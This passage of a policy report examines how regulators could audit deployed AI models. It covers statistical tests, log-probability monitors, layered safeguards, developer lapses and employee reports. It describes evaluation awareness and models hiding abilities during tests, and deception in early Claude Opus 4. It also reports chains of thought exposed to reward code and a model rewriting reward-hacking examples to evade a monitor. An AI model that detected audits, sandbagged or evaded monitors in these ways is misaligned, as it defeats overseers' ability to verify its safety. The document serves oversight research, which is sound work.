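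The test also detected further training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of computer code. After the model had trained on each example once, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the test's prompts had nothing to do with code. This is encouraging for a regulator that doesn't know which behaviors to check, because fine-tuning for one purpose tends to alter a model's answers to unrelated prompts too. But the same sensitivity means the test will also flag harmless fine-tuning.

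They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven served something detectably different from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

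### Looking for lost safety training

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine an authority that has certified a model and can afterwards access it only as a customer would. This is the case closest to a licensing regulator's. They score each answer for one kind of behaviour instead of comparing all the text. In their main experiments, a separate program rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1.

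Their test works like a series of bets. The regulator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets, prompt by prompt, that the two models' scores differ. After each prompt it multiplies its money by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b is the approved model's score, b′ is the deployed model's score, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to bet. The number ε sets how much change the regulator will tolerate. If the models behave alike, no way of betting makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A regulator that announces a change only when it has $20 therefore keeps its false-positive rate at 5%, however often it looks at the results. That solves the problem of monthly testing.

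The number of prompts needed depends on how quickly the bets make money. If ε is zero and the regulator's money typically grows by 1% with each prompt, it will reach $20 after about 300 prompts.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With 2,000 answers, the test detected the least altered versions of Llama-3 8B almost 80% of the time, and it detected the more altered ones with fewer answers. It wrongly flagged unaltered models less than 5% of the time.

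The same researchers also trained Llama-3 on several sets of ordinary tasks, and its toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version, trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that somebody had deliberately trained to refuse less. A regulator that found such a model would know that its safety had deteriorated, but could not conclude from its answers that anyone had meant to weaken it.

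The method requires a program that can score the behaviour being tested. Toxicity is fairly easy to score, but Richter and colleagues think deception and deliberate underperformance may be hard to judge from a prompt and its answer alone. They also warn that the test is not designed to find changes that appear only in rare situations, such as when a prompt contains a hidden phrase that switches off the model's refusals.

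### When only some requests go to another model

Substituting another model for the approved one saves money if the substitute is cheaper to run, and may attract customers if they think the approved model refuses too much. Some of the evidence that substitution happens comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to official models, and found signs that some of them were not using the model they advertised. A regulator should therefore query the developer's own service, or it may blame the developer for a reseller's substitution.

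*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the available methods work against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Asking a model its name is nearly useless, because the provider can instruct it to give any name. Programs trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart, but they were right only about half the time, no better than chance, when distinguishing a model from its quantized version.

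The MMD test did little better. When the provider answered 20% of requests with a quantized version, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version. That is far below the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues reported with a similar design, so a regulator shouldn't count on matching their result.

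A provider can also evade an audit by detecting it. If it recognises a well-known test question or notices someone repeatedly sending the same prompt, it can answer with the approved model and serve the substitute to everyone else, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. A regulator can make detection harder by writing fresh prompts that look like ordinary requests, sending each only once and using several accounts. But Gao and colleagues' test requires repeated answers to the same prompt, which makes an audit easier to recognise.

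*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt. The auditor runs the approved model on its own computers and calculates how surprising each token of a returned answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate changes in settings, such as a higher temperature, make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. A substitute model produces some answers that remain very surprising after the auditor corrects for this shift. The auditor counts these and raises an alarm if there are too many.

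Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested their own test on two models with about 30 billion parameters. With 200 requests, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 endpoints they classed as honest. They also simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. The test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. Their adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, which they tried on short answers, never caught it.

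The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the auditor sent 400 requests and the older release answered a quarter of them. A frontier developer that neglected its safety fine-tuning would be serving a model closely related to the approved one, so the change might be more like a swap between releases than a swap between rival companies' models.

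### Changes too small to see in ordinary answers

Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Customers see only the chosen token, though some providers also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. If the probability of a word falls from 60% to 58%, a tester would need thousands of answers to detect the change from the text alone, but might detect it from a handful of log probabilities.

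Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap monitor on this principle. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the monitor averages ten replies and compares them with the averages from an earlier set:

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two sets, and m is the number of tokens that appear in either set. As with the MMD, shuffling the replies between the sets shows how large S gets by chance.

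In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the monitor scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, checking a model every hour would cost 14 cents a year. The monitor was less able to detect fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights, because it alters the model much less.

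The monitor works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. According to a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned the 20 highest log probabilities and Anthropic returned none. A licence could require developers to give the regulator log probabilities.

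*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely to come first in the model's reply. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a tie it switches between the two. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

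Their monitor uses five such prompts and asks each one three times per check. An unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, chance of giving the same word all three times on one prompt, and about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. In controlled tests, the monitor was nearly as accurate as the one that uses log probabilities, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. It found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

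| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per test | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from both models | 250 | Median power of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models, with 5% false positives |
| Richter and colleagues | Text from both models and a program that scores the behaviour | Up to 2,000 | Almost 80% power against the least altered versions of one model, with under 5% false positives |
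| Mei and colleagues | Text from the deployed model and the approved model's weights | 200 | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 cases, with up to 6.9% false positives |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log probabilities and an earlier set of replies | 10 | Ranks an altered model above an unaltered one 92% of the time |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Text at a temperature of zero and an earlier set of replies | 15 | Ranks an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time |

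The last two methods compare a model only with its own past. If the developer weakened the model before the regulator collected the first replies, these methods would treat the weakened model as normal. They also run so often that false alarms can accumulate. A regulator that tested one endpoint every hour with a false-positive rate of 1% would get about 88 false alarms a year. Both groups of researchers therefore set stricter rules when they monitored real services. In 2026, for example, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

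### Why a changed model may not be a neglected one

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used a log-probability monitor to track 189 endpoints for more than four months. They recorded 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In the 2026 study, eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days.

Only one of those eight changes clearly matched a public announcement, a changelog entry in which Together AI said it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The researchers' monitor can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. A regulator with the power to demand an answer would get further, but it would still start with only the date of a change.

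A change that a test detects may be one the regulator allowed, such as the training against new threats that Salvador would permit after release. The regulator could take a new reference sample after each such update to avoid repeated alarms, but it would then have to check each update or risk accepting a weakened model as the new reference.

Small numerical differences can also change what a model writes. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine handles at once. *BlockLock* (2026) describes two runs of the same prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using the same type of chip and no deliberate randomness. At the 280th token, one candidate token scored 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in the other. This changed which token scored highest, and the two answers differed from there on. Cai and colleagues compared two models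 running on their own computers with the same models at commercial providers. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

A regulator can allow for such noise if it knows what causes it. Gao and colleagues raised an alarm only if an endpoint differed from the published weights at both of two common levels of precision. Mei and colleagues calibrated their test on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. But every allowance makes the test less sensitive, and forgetting one can lead to a false accusation. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, their test flagged one model's own developer in 27% of audits of short answers.

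The auditor could remove much of the randomness if the developer disclosed the seed, the starting value used to generate the sequence of numbers with which a program picks tokens. The auditor could then run the approved model with the same seed and check the answer token by token, allowing for rounding. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD test makes no use of a shared seed and compares only overall distributions.

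System prompts cause larger differences. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider puts before each user's message, for example to set the model's tone. The provider of one endpoint in Mei and colleagues' study openly added a system prompt, and the test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the provider may have served exactly the model it advertised. But a system prompt can also remove a protection. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on the platform X on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, as Chauvin and colleagues recount.

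Those incidents raise different questions about blame, but they would look much the same in a statistical test. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 would also look similar. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, and they went unnoticed for weeks. An outside monitor might have found them sooner.

To show that a change is a breach, the regulator therefore has to check what the licence required. It can make this easier by writing measurable requirements into the licence. Suppose the model deployment card requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a certain class of dangerous requests. The regulator can then test the deployed model against that figure. If the true rate has fallen to 90%, a test with about 150 prompts has an 80% chance of showing that it is below 95%, at a 5% false-positive rate. The regulator doesn't need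 a copy of the approved model, and the test works even if the developer has updated the model since approval.

A result below such a floor doesn't identify which measure failed. To find the cause, the regulator has to go back to the hashes and the developer's records, though an inspector can use the tests to work out which week to look at. A model can also meet the floor when one safeguard isn't working, because another may block the requests that the first one misses.

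### The reference copy and the models nobody outside can query

Gao and colleagues could download the approved version of each model because Meta had published its weights. The developers of Claude and ChatGPT keep their models' weights secret, so a regulator would have to get a trusted reference some other way.

A regulator could hold a copy of the weights. This gives the regulator the most freedom, since it can send the copy any prompt at any time and use methods that need the weights, such as Mei and colleagues'. But a second copy also gives thieves another place to attack, and running a frontier model takes expensive hardware and skilled staff.

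The developer could instead keep the approved version running on its own machines for the regulator to query. A hardware attestation could show that the weights match the approved hash. This protects the weights better, but the regulator then sends its prompts to the company it is checking, which could study them and learn to recognize an audit.

The cheapest option is to store a large set of the model's answers at the time of approval. Later, the regulator sends the same prompts to the deployed model and compares the new answers with the old. But it can't add prompts afterwards, so it has to guess in advance which ones will matter. If the prompts leak, the developer can prepare for them.

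Any reference has to cover the whole approved system, not just the weights. If the public service has an input filter and a system prompt but the reference copy has neither, the two will give different answers from the first day, even if the developer has kept every safeguard in place.

A reference copy does not help a regulator test a model that outsiders cannot access. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and during that time a regulator with an ordinary customer account cannot query them. To cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, the regulator would need either a right to test internal models or evaluators inside the company with white-box access.

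### Models that recognise a test

The comparison relies on the model answering a regulator as it would answer anyone else. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025, cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) reported the same of frontier models. It used transcripts of ordinary use and of tests that developers describe in their system cards, and measured how reliably models could tell the two apart.

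They also found that the measurements are unreliable. The choice of model used to write the transcripts of ordinary use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results and could change how the models ranked. Wording mattered too, since a prompt that worked well for getting one model to identify tests could leave another doing no better than chance. A regulator therefore can't use a published figure for how often a model recognises tests to correct its own results for this effect.

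Evaluation awareness can make a model's refusal rate differ between tests and real use, even if the developer has changed nothing. For example, a model might refuse 98% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises three-quarters of the regulator's test prompts, it will refuse 96% of them, compared with 90% of dangerous requests from real users. A comparison of 280 prompts from each setting would probably find a statistically significant difference. The regulator might then suspect that the developer had weakened the model after approval, even though its weights, filters and settings were the same as before.

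The developer might be at fault in such a case, for instance if it knew about the problem and kept quiet, or its own tests might have failed to reveal it. The regulator can't assume that a gap arose by accident, because a model can be made to hide abilities during testing. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

Sending the same prompts in the same form to the approved and deployed models helps to distinguish a change in the model from a reaction to being tested. The prompts should look like ordinary requests. If both models refuse 90% of the prompts, the deployed model probably hasn't changed, and the earlier tests overstated how safe it was. If the approved model refuses 98% and the deployed one 90%, something has changed since approval.

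Agreement between the two versions is less reassuring if the prompts look like a test. A developer might have weakened a model's safeguards in a way that shows only when the model classifies a prompt as coming from a real user. Both versions would then refuse the regulator's prompts equally often, and a larger sample would not reveal the difference. The regulator would be more likely to detect it in conversations from actual use, but the developer holds those, and privacy rules may prevent it from sharing them.

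## How layered safeguards can hide a missing one

Developers give their models overlapping safeguards because no single one is reliable, and each new one should stop some of what the others miss. But this overlap also hides faults from anyone who tests the system from outside. Salvador worried in *Certified Safe* that verification would get harder as developers added protections, and a simple calculation shows how quickly the difficulty grows.

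### One request through Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Their purpose is to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose somebody asks for help with a biological weapon. The request could meet five layers, of which the system prompt is a general feature of chatbots and the other four come from Anthropic's account:

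1. The system prompt, which Anthropic or a business customer writes, may tell the model to keep to certain subjects.
2. An input filter reads the request and can block it. Anthropic's filters are themselves language models. The company trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations.
3. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its safety fine-tuning.
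4. If the model starts to answer, an output filter reads the answer and can stop it.
5. Slower and more powerful software later searches the conversations for signs that somebody got past the filters. It can't take back an answer, but it tells Anthropic what to repair.

Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a technique that reliably defeats the filters, and hires firms to look for such techniques on public forums and black markets.

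A tester sees only the service's response, so they can't tell which layer blocked a request unless the service words each kind of block differently. If the input filter blocked it, the tester has learned nothing about the other layers, which might all be off.

A tester who asks about the wrong subject won't reach some layers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the new filters initially covered only biological weapons, so any number of requests for help with burglary would not have shown whether they were running.

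A company may also leave a filter off deliberately. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the filters because their legitimate work requires it, and it said it might turn off the new protections if it concluded that the model was not dangerous enough to need them. A regulator that found an unfiltered account would have to find out whether the company had exempted it.

How visible a fault is also depends on what the system does when a filter breaks. Customers will complain within minutes if it returns an error message, but they will notice nothing if it answers without the filter. Anthropic wrote that it would treat a period when its output filters were down and the model answered harmful questions as somewhat worse than a period when a general way past the filters was available. It expected such events to be rare. A licence could make these faults obvious by requiring the system to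 stop answering whenever a filter fails.

### Four layers and 10,000 requests

Suppose a system has four layers and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Suppose also that the layers are independent, so that a request that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the developer drops one of the four layers, the share of harmful requests that get through rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. The system still blocks 99.9% of them, so a tester who sends 100 harmful requests has about a 90% chance of seeing them all blocked.

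With 10,000 serious requests, the tester can expect one success if all four layers work and ten if one is missing. If five or more successes count as a warning, an intact system would trigger the warning about 0.4% of the time, and a system with a missing layer about 97% of the time. The test is good if the regulator can afford it and the layers are independent.

The layers probably aren't independent. The same company builds them all, often from similar examples, and a harmful request that one language model misses may well get past another. Suppose that no layer can detect one harmful request in 1,000, and that the layers are independent for the rest. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, about 11 should then succeed with four layers and about 20 with three. To keep false alarms near 0.5%, the tester can raise the alarm only after 21 successes, and will then catch the missing layer less than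 half the time.

| Test | Expected successes with four layers | Expected successes with three layers | Successes that count as a warning | False alarms | Missing layer caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, independent layers | 0.1 | 1 | 2 or more | 0.5% | 26% |
| 10,000 requests, independent layers | 1 | 10 | 5 or more | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 gets past every layer | 11 | 20 | 21 or more | 0.5% | 44% |

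In the last case, the tester could get back to about 97% by sending nearly four times as many requests. But if the missing layer caught only what the others also catch, no number of requests would reveal its absence, because removing it would not change what gets blocked. The removal would cause harm only later, when another layer failed and the expected backup was missing.

### What 10,000 serious attempts would cost

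The calculation assumes requests from people who are trying hard, since the layers stop nearly all crude requests. To gauge how much effort this takes, consider a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of its filters. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four spent at least 33 hours on the challenge, and 50 on average. At that average, the top reward of $26,000 works out to about $520 an hour.

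At that rate, 10,000 one-hour attempts would cost $5.2 million. If every attempt lasted as long as the average successful one, they would cost $260 million, and the regulator would have to pay again each time it repeated the test.

Paying only for successes, as Anthropic does, is much cheaper. But a reward scheme doesn't count the people who tried and gave up, so the regulator can't work out a failure rate. If three reports arrive in one month and none the month before, a filter may have lapsed, or more people may have been trying.

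Software can send thousands of requests for very little money. Anthropic tested its filters on about 10,000 prompts, made by disguising 25 dangerous biology questions in ways it already knew about. The filters blocked 99.7%, so about 30 got through. The test can reveal that a filter has got worse at handling old tricks, but it shows little about how the filter would handle new ones. It is also smaller than it looks, because each question accounts for about 400 prompts on average, and a filter that failed to recognise one question could miss hundreds of prompts.

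Somebody also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic graded answers by how many important details they contained. The answers that people extracted usually contained fewer than answers from a version of the model without safety training. On one question, they scored 6.0 on average, against 9.6 for the unrestricted version. A regulator with a strict definition of success would count fewer successful attacks, and would need more requests to see a difference.

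The result also depends on when the regulator tests. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known way past its protections would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. A regulator that tested on such a day might get past the protections many times even though every layer was running as planned. It would do better to spread its requests over several weeks.

### Why nobody notices the first lapse

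The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar problem in heavy industry and transport. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he argued that layered defences tend to decay when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. If one defence fails, the others still prevent an accident, so people may not notice the failure. He added that whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts others have already taken, and that nobody in the organisation may be able to see them all.

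Filters for AI models create the same kind of pressure. They use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and both cost the developer money. An engineer who loosens a filter will see customer complaints fall that week and, if the other layers hold, won't see any harm.

Anthropic has made this kind of trade-off. The filters in its product were smaller than the ones participants attacked in its challenge, and it aimed to block fewer requests by mistake. It acknowledged that the product might therefore be less robust than the challenge results implied. Anthropic disclosed the change and tested the new filters before release, so this wasn't neglect. But a series of small, undisclosed steps in the same direction could leave a layer with little effect.

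A made-up example shows how lapses could add up. Suppose each of four layers has a 2% chance each month of failing without anyone noticing. After a year without checks, there is about a 62% chance that at least one layer is off and about a 20% chance that two or more are. With two layers off, one harmful request in 100 gets through instead of one in 10,000. If somebody checks and repairs every layer each month, the chance of finding two or more off at any check is about 0.2%.

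Rasmussen's argument may apply less strongly to AI than to a chemical plant, because members of the public can earn rewards for breaking AI safeguards. Outsiders attack Claude's filters all the time, and some report what they find. They will probably notice if a filter is off, at least if they work on the subject it covers. They are much less likely to notice if the later monitoring has stopped, because it didn't block their requests in real time even when it was running.

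### Configuration drift

The constant updates that make audit findings go out of date can also cause layers to lapse. Engineers call the result configuration drift, in which the system gradually moves away from the approved version, often without any single change that looks important.

Good safety work causes some of this drift. When Anthropic learned of new attacks, it could train a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, though deploying it might take days. In one experiment, such retraining cut the success rate of attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of advanced biology questions mistakenly blocked in one test set from 17.9% to 21.5%, which gives the developer a reason to adjust the filter again. After a few rounds, the filter in use may have little in common with the one the regulator examined.

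Brundage and colleagues want things that change faster to be checked more often. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest changes, including configuration drift and changes in the behaviour of the service that customers connect to.

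Checking the parts separately is still not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole system or company. They argue that risk comes from how software, hardware and management interact.

A filter might send an alert whenever it blocks a request, and monitoring software might count those alerts to decide which accounts staff should review. Suppose an update changes the format of the alerts, and the monitoring software can no longer read them. The filter would still pass its own test because it still blocks requests, and the monitoring software would pass a test that uses alerts in the old format. But someone could now make hundreds of forbidden requests without anyone reviewing the account. To find this fault, an auditor has to send a forbidden request through the live system and trace the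 alert to the staff who should review the account.

### Lapses that developers missed

Developers know far more about their systems than a regulator does, and they have still overlooked lapses of their own.

While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model would often follow clearly harmful instructions if they came in the system prompt. When asked in one test to help sell sham medical products, early versions complied almost every time. Staff later discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not think this was the only cause, and it had to change its fine-tuning in several ways to correct the behaviour. It reported that the final model very rarely acted like this.

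Apollo Research had tested one of those early versions and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic against using the model even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of these findings, though not all, to the same weakness. Apollo could see the deception, but it could not have learned from the model's answers that a dataset was missing. This omission affected nearly every request of a certain kind. A smaller one might not have caused problems noticeable enough to make anyone investigate.

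Another lapse, which lasted through several models, involved the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. As one more layer of safeguards, developers search this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This is useful only if the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a program called the reward code scores what the model does. If that program also has access to the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score instead of revealing its intentions.

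In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had already affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much it had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

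The layer was still there after the error. Staff could read the chains of thought as before, and the text may have looked normal, but they had less reason to believe it.

Anthropic gave much less detail in the model's system card. It mentioned an incident that could have influenced how the model uses its reasoning and referred readers to a separate document. A regulator that checked commitments only against system cards would not have learned the cause or the 8% figure.

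Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error should have been easy to catch. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) Someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. With an error rate of 8%, the chance that none of them would show the error is about 1 in 4,000. But the person checking would have needed to know that a visible chain of thought was a fault, and Redwood suspects that the company had not made this clear to everyone. Redwood also guesses that many groups were building training tasks and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, this was a case of what Rasmussen described, though Redwood calls its account speculation.

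An earlier error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find by reading random samples. According to Redwood, it affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, so someone who read 100 at random would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing an affected one. Redwood suggests a better test, which is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the score changes. A computer can repeat this many thousands of times.

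In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the scoring. OpenAI then disclosed that it had accidentally scored them in some training runs too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, several generations of Instant models and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. So specialists who followed the subject closely, and had heard from people who knew about OpenAI's precautions, still believed a safeguard was intact when it was not.

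OpenAI found no clear sign that the errors had made its models' reasoning less informative, though it could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The practical harm in OpenAI's case was therefore probably small. Redwood also noted that Anthropic relied little on chains of thought to argue that its models were safe, and that the company might take more care over the safeguards it does rely on.

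These examples show that a developer can break its own rule across several models without knowing it. They can't show how many lapses remain undiscovered, because they all come from developers that found a lapse and chose to publish it.

### Testing one layer at a time

The obvious remedy is to test each layer with the others switched off. To test the input filter, for example, the tester puts it in front of a version of the model without safety training, turns off the output filter, and sends harmful requests. Every request the filter misses then gets an answer. If the filter misses 10% of harmful requests, about ten in 100 will get through, and if it is off, all 100 will. The same check from outside took 10,000 requests, but here even five are nearly enough to tell whether the filter is on, because a working filter would let all five through only once in 100,000 tries.

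Detecting a partial weakening takes more requests, but testing the filter alone still makes it feasible. If the filter's miss rate has risen from 10% to 15%, a few hundred requests will usually reveal the change. If testers instead sent 10,000 requests through all four layers, the same change would raise the expected number of successes only from 1 to 1.5.

Developers already have most of what this requires. Anthropic makes versions of its models without safety training for its own tests. It has also separately tested one monitoring layer, the software that checks for misconduct during training. It ran a key part of that software on examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The software detected about 90% of the examples often enough to treat the problem as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the examples to make them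 harder to detect. After one attempt, all of them still counted as severe. After repeated attempts, in which the model had access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer did.

Results like these would be very useful to a regulator because each gives a figure for a single layer, which testers can measure again the next year. Outside customers can't switch layers off, so testers need the kind of access a company's own evaluators have. The tests should also run on a separate copy of the system, since turning off filters in the live one would put the public at risk.

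The second part of the remedy is an approved list of settings. For each product, it would record the model and filter versions, how strict each filter is, the system prompt, the exempt accounts, and what happens when a filter fails. Software would compare the live system with the list every hour and report any difference. Each authorised change would be recorded in the list, along with the name of the person who approved it.

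Anthropic promised something similar in 2025. It said it would inventory the models across its products to see whether it could still provide filters, access controls and monitoring for each, and would test whether the safeguards performed consistently. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, a senior officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But the company carries out these checks itself. To check independently, a regulator would need the inventory, a record of how safeguards differ between products, and a way to confirm that the comparison covers every product.

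Both measures can miss differences between the test copy and the live system. A filter may work on the test machine while a fault in the live service lets some requests bypass it. One solution is to program each filter to block its own harmless code phrase, which all the other layers ignore. A regulator could then send the phrase in a single request from an ordinary account, and an answer would mean that the filter was not running. This shows whether the filter is on but not how well it works, and a dishonest developer could keep blocking the phrase after the filter had stopped blocking anything else.

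A list of settings covers only what someone thought to include. Neither the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training nor the reward code's access to the chain of thought was a setting of the finished product. Now that both problems are known, a regulator could add them to a list for training, but the next omission may be of a different kind.

A layer of testing can also miss problems because the tests are too short or too easy. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent on internal systems, and found no reason to hold it back further. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic concluded that the tests had not pushed the model hard enough in long tasks and that the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in them. The monitoring caught what the tests had missed, but if it had lapsed,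 Anthropic would have been left with only the clean test result.

Finally, a filter can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Attackers learn from one another, and Anthropic expected them to develop techniques suited to its filters. A filter that missed 10% of serious requests in January might miss 30% by December with the same settings. The hourly comparison would show no differences all year, and rerunning January's test might give the same result. To detect the decline, the regulator would need new test requests from people who had kept up with the attackers' techniques.

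## Reports from employees

An engineer who knows that a filter stopped working on Tuesday can simply tell a regulator, while finding the same fault from outside the company could take 10,000 carefully written requests. Employees also know what the company planned to do, what it did, and often why the two differ. If the record of a March evaluation is missing, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a machine failed or a manager cancelled the test to save a week. An employee who got the manager's message can tell the regulator what happened, much as a Volkswagen employee could tell American regulators the truth about the company's emissions software.

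### The path of a report

Suppose an engineer sees that her team skipped the twelfth of the 20 evaluations that a licence requires during training.

An employee may know that a test didn't run but not that the licence required it. A compliance officer may know the requirement but rely on a spreadsheet that wrongly lists the test as complete. Neither can recognise the breach until they share what they know. Redwood Research suspected that a similar gap in knowledge lay behind the scoring errors at Anthropic. A regulator could cheaply reduce the problem by making developers give all technical staff a plain list of the required measures and their due dates.

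An employee who notices a safety or security lapse then has to choose whom to tell. Her manager can correct the lapse fastest, unless the manager ordered it. An embedded evaluator would understand the technical details but can't order the company to do anything, and may face limits on publishing what the employee reports. A government office can demand records and impose fines, but may have few people who understand what she is describing.

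The regulator then has to check her report, because she could be wrong, but this is far easier than an audit without a tip. An auditor who samples evaluations at random will often miss one or two gaps, while one who knows about the twelfth checkpoint needs only that checkpoint's record. The regulator shouldn't ask for that record alone, because perhaps only four people knew about the omission and the company could guess who had reported it. It could ask for ten records in a routine inspection, including the one for the twelfth checkpoint.

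Tips from employees can also help a regulator that has legal powers but gets poor answers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations. An employee who knew which internal reports existed could help the state request them by name.

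If the tip proves correct, the regulator can fine the developer, suspend its approval, or order it to run the missing test on the saved checkpoint.

Several people usually know about a lapse, which improves the regulator's chances of hearing about it. If five employees know and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the regulator has about a 41% chance of hearing from at least one. If fear cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 2%, the regulator's chance falls to about 10%. One well-publicised dismissal could also frighten all five into silence.

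### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so people who leave have a lot to lose if they speak out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

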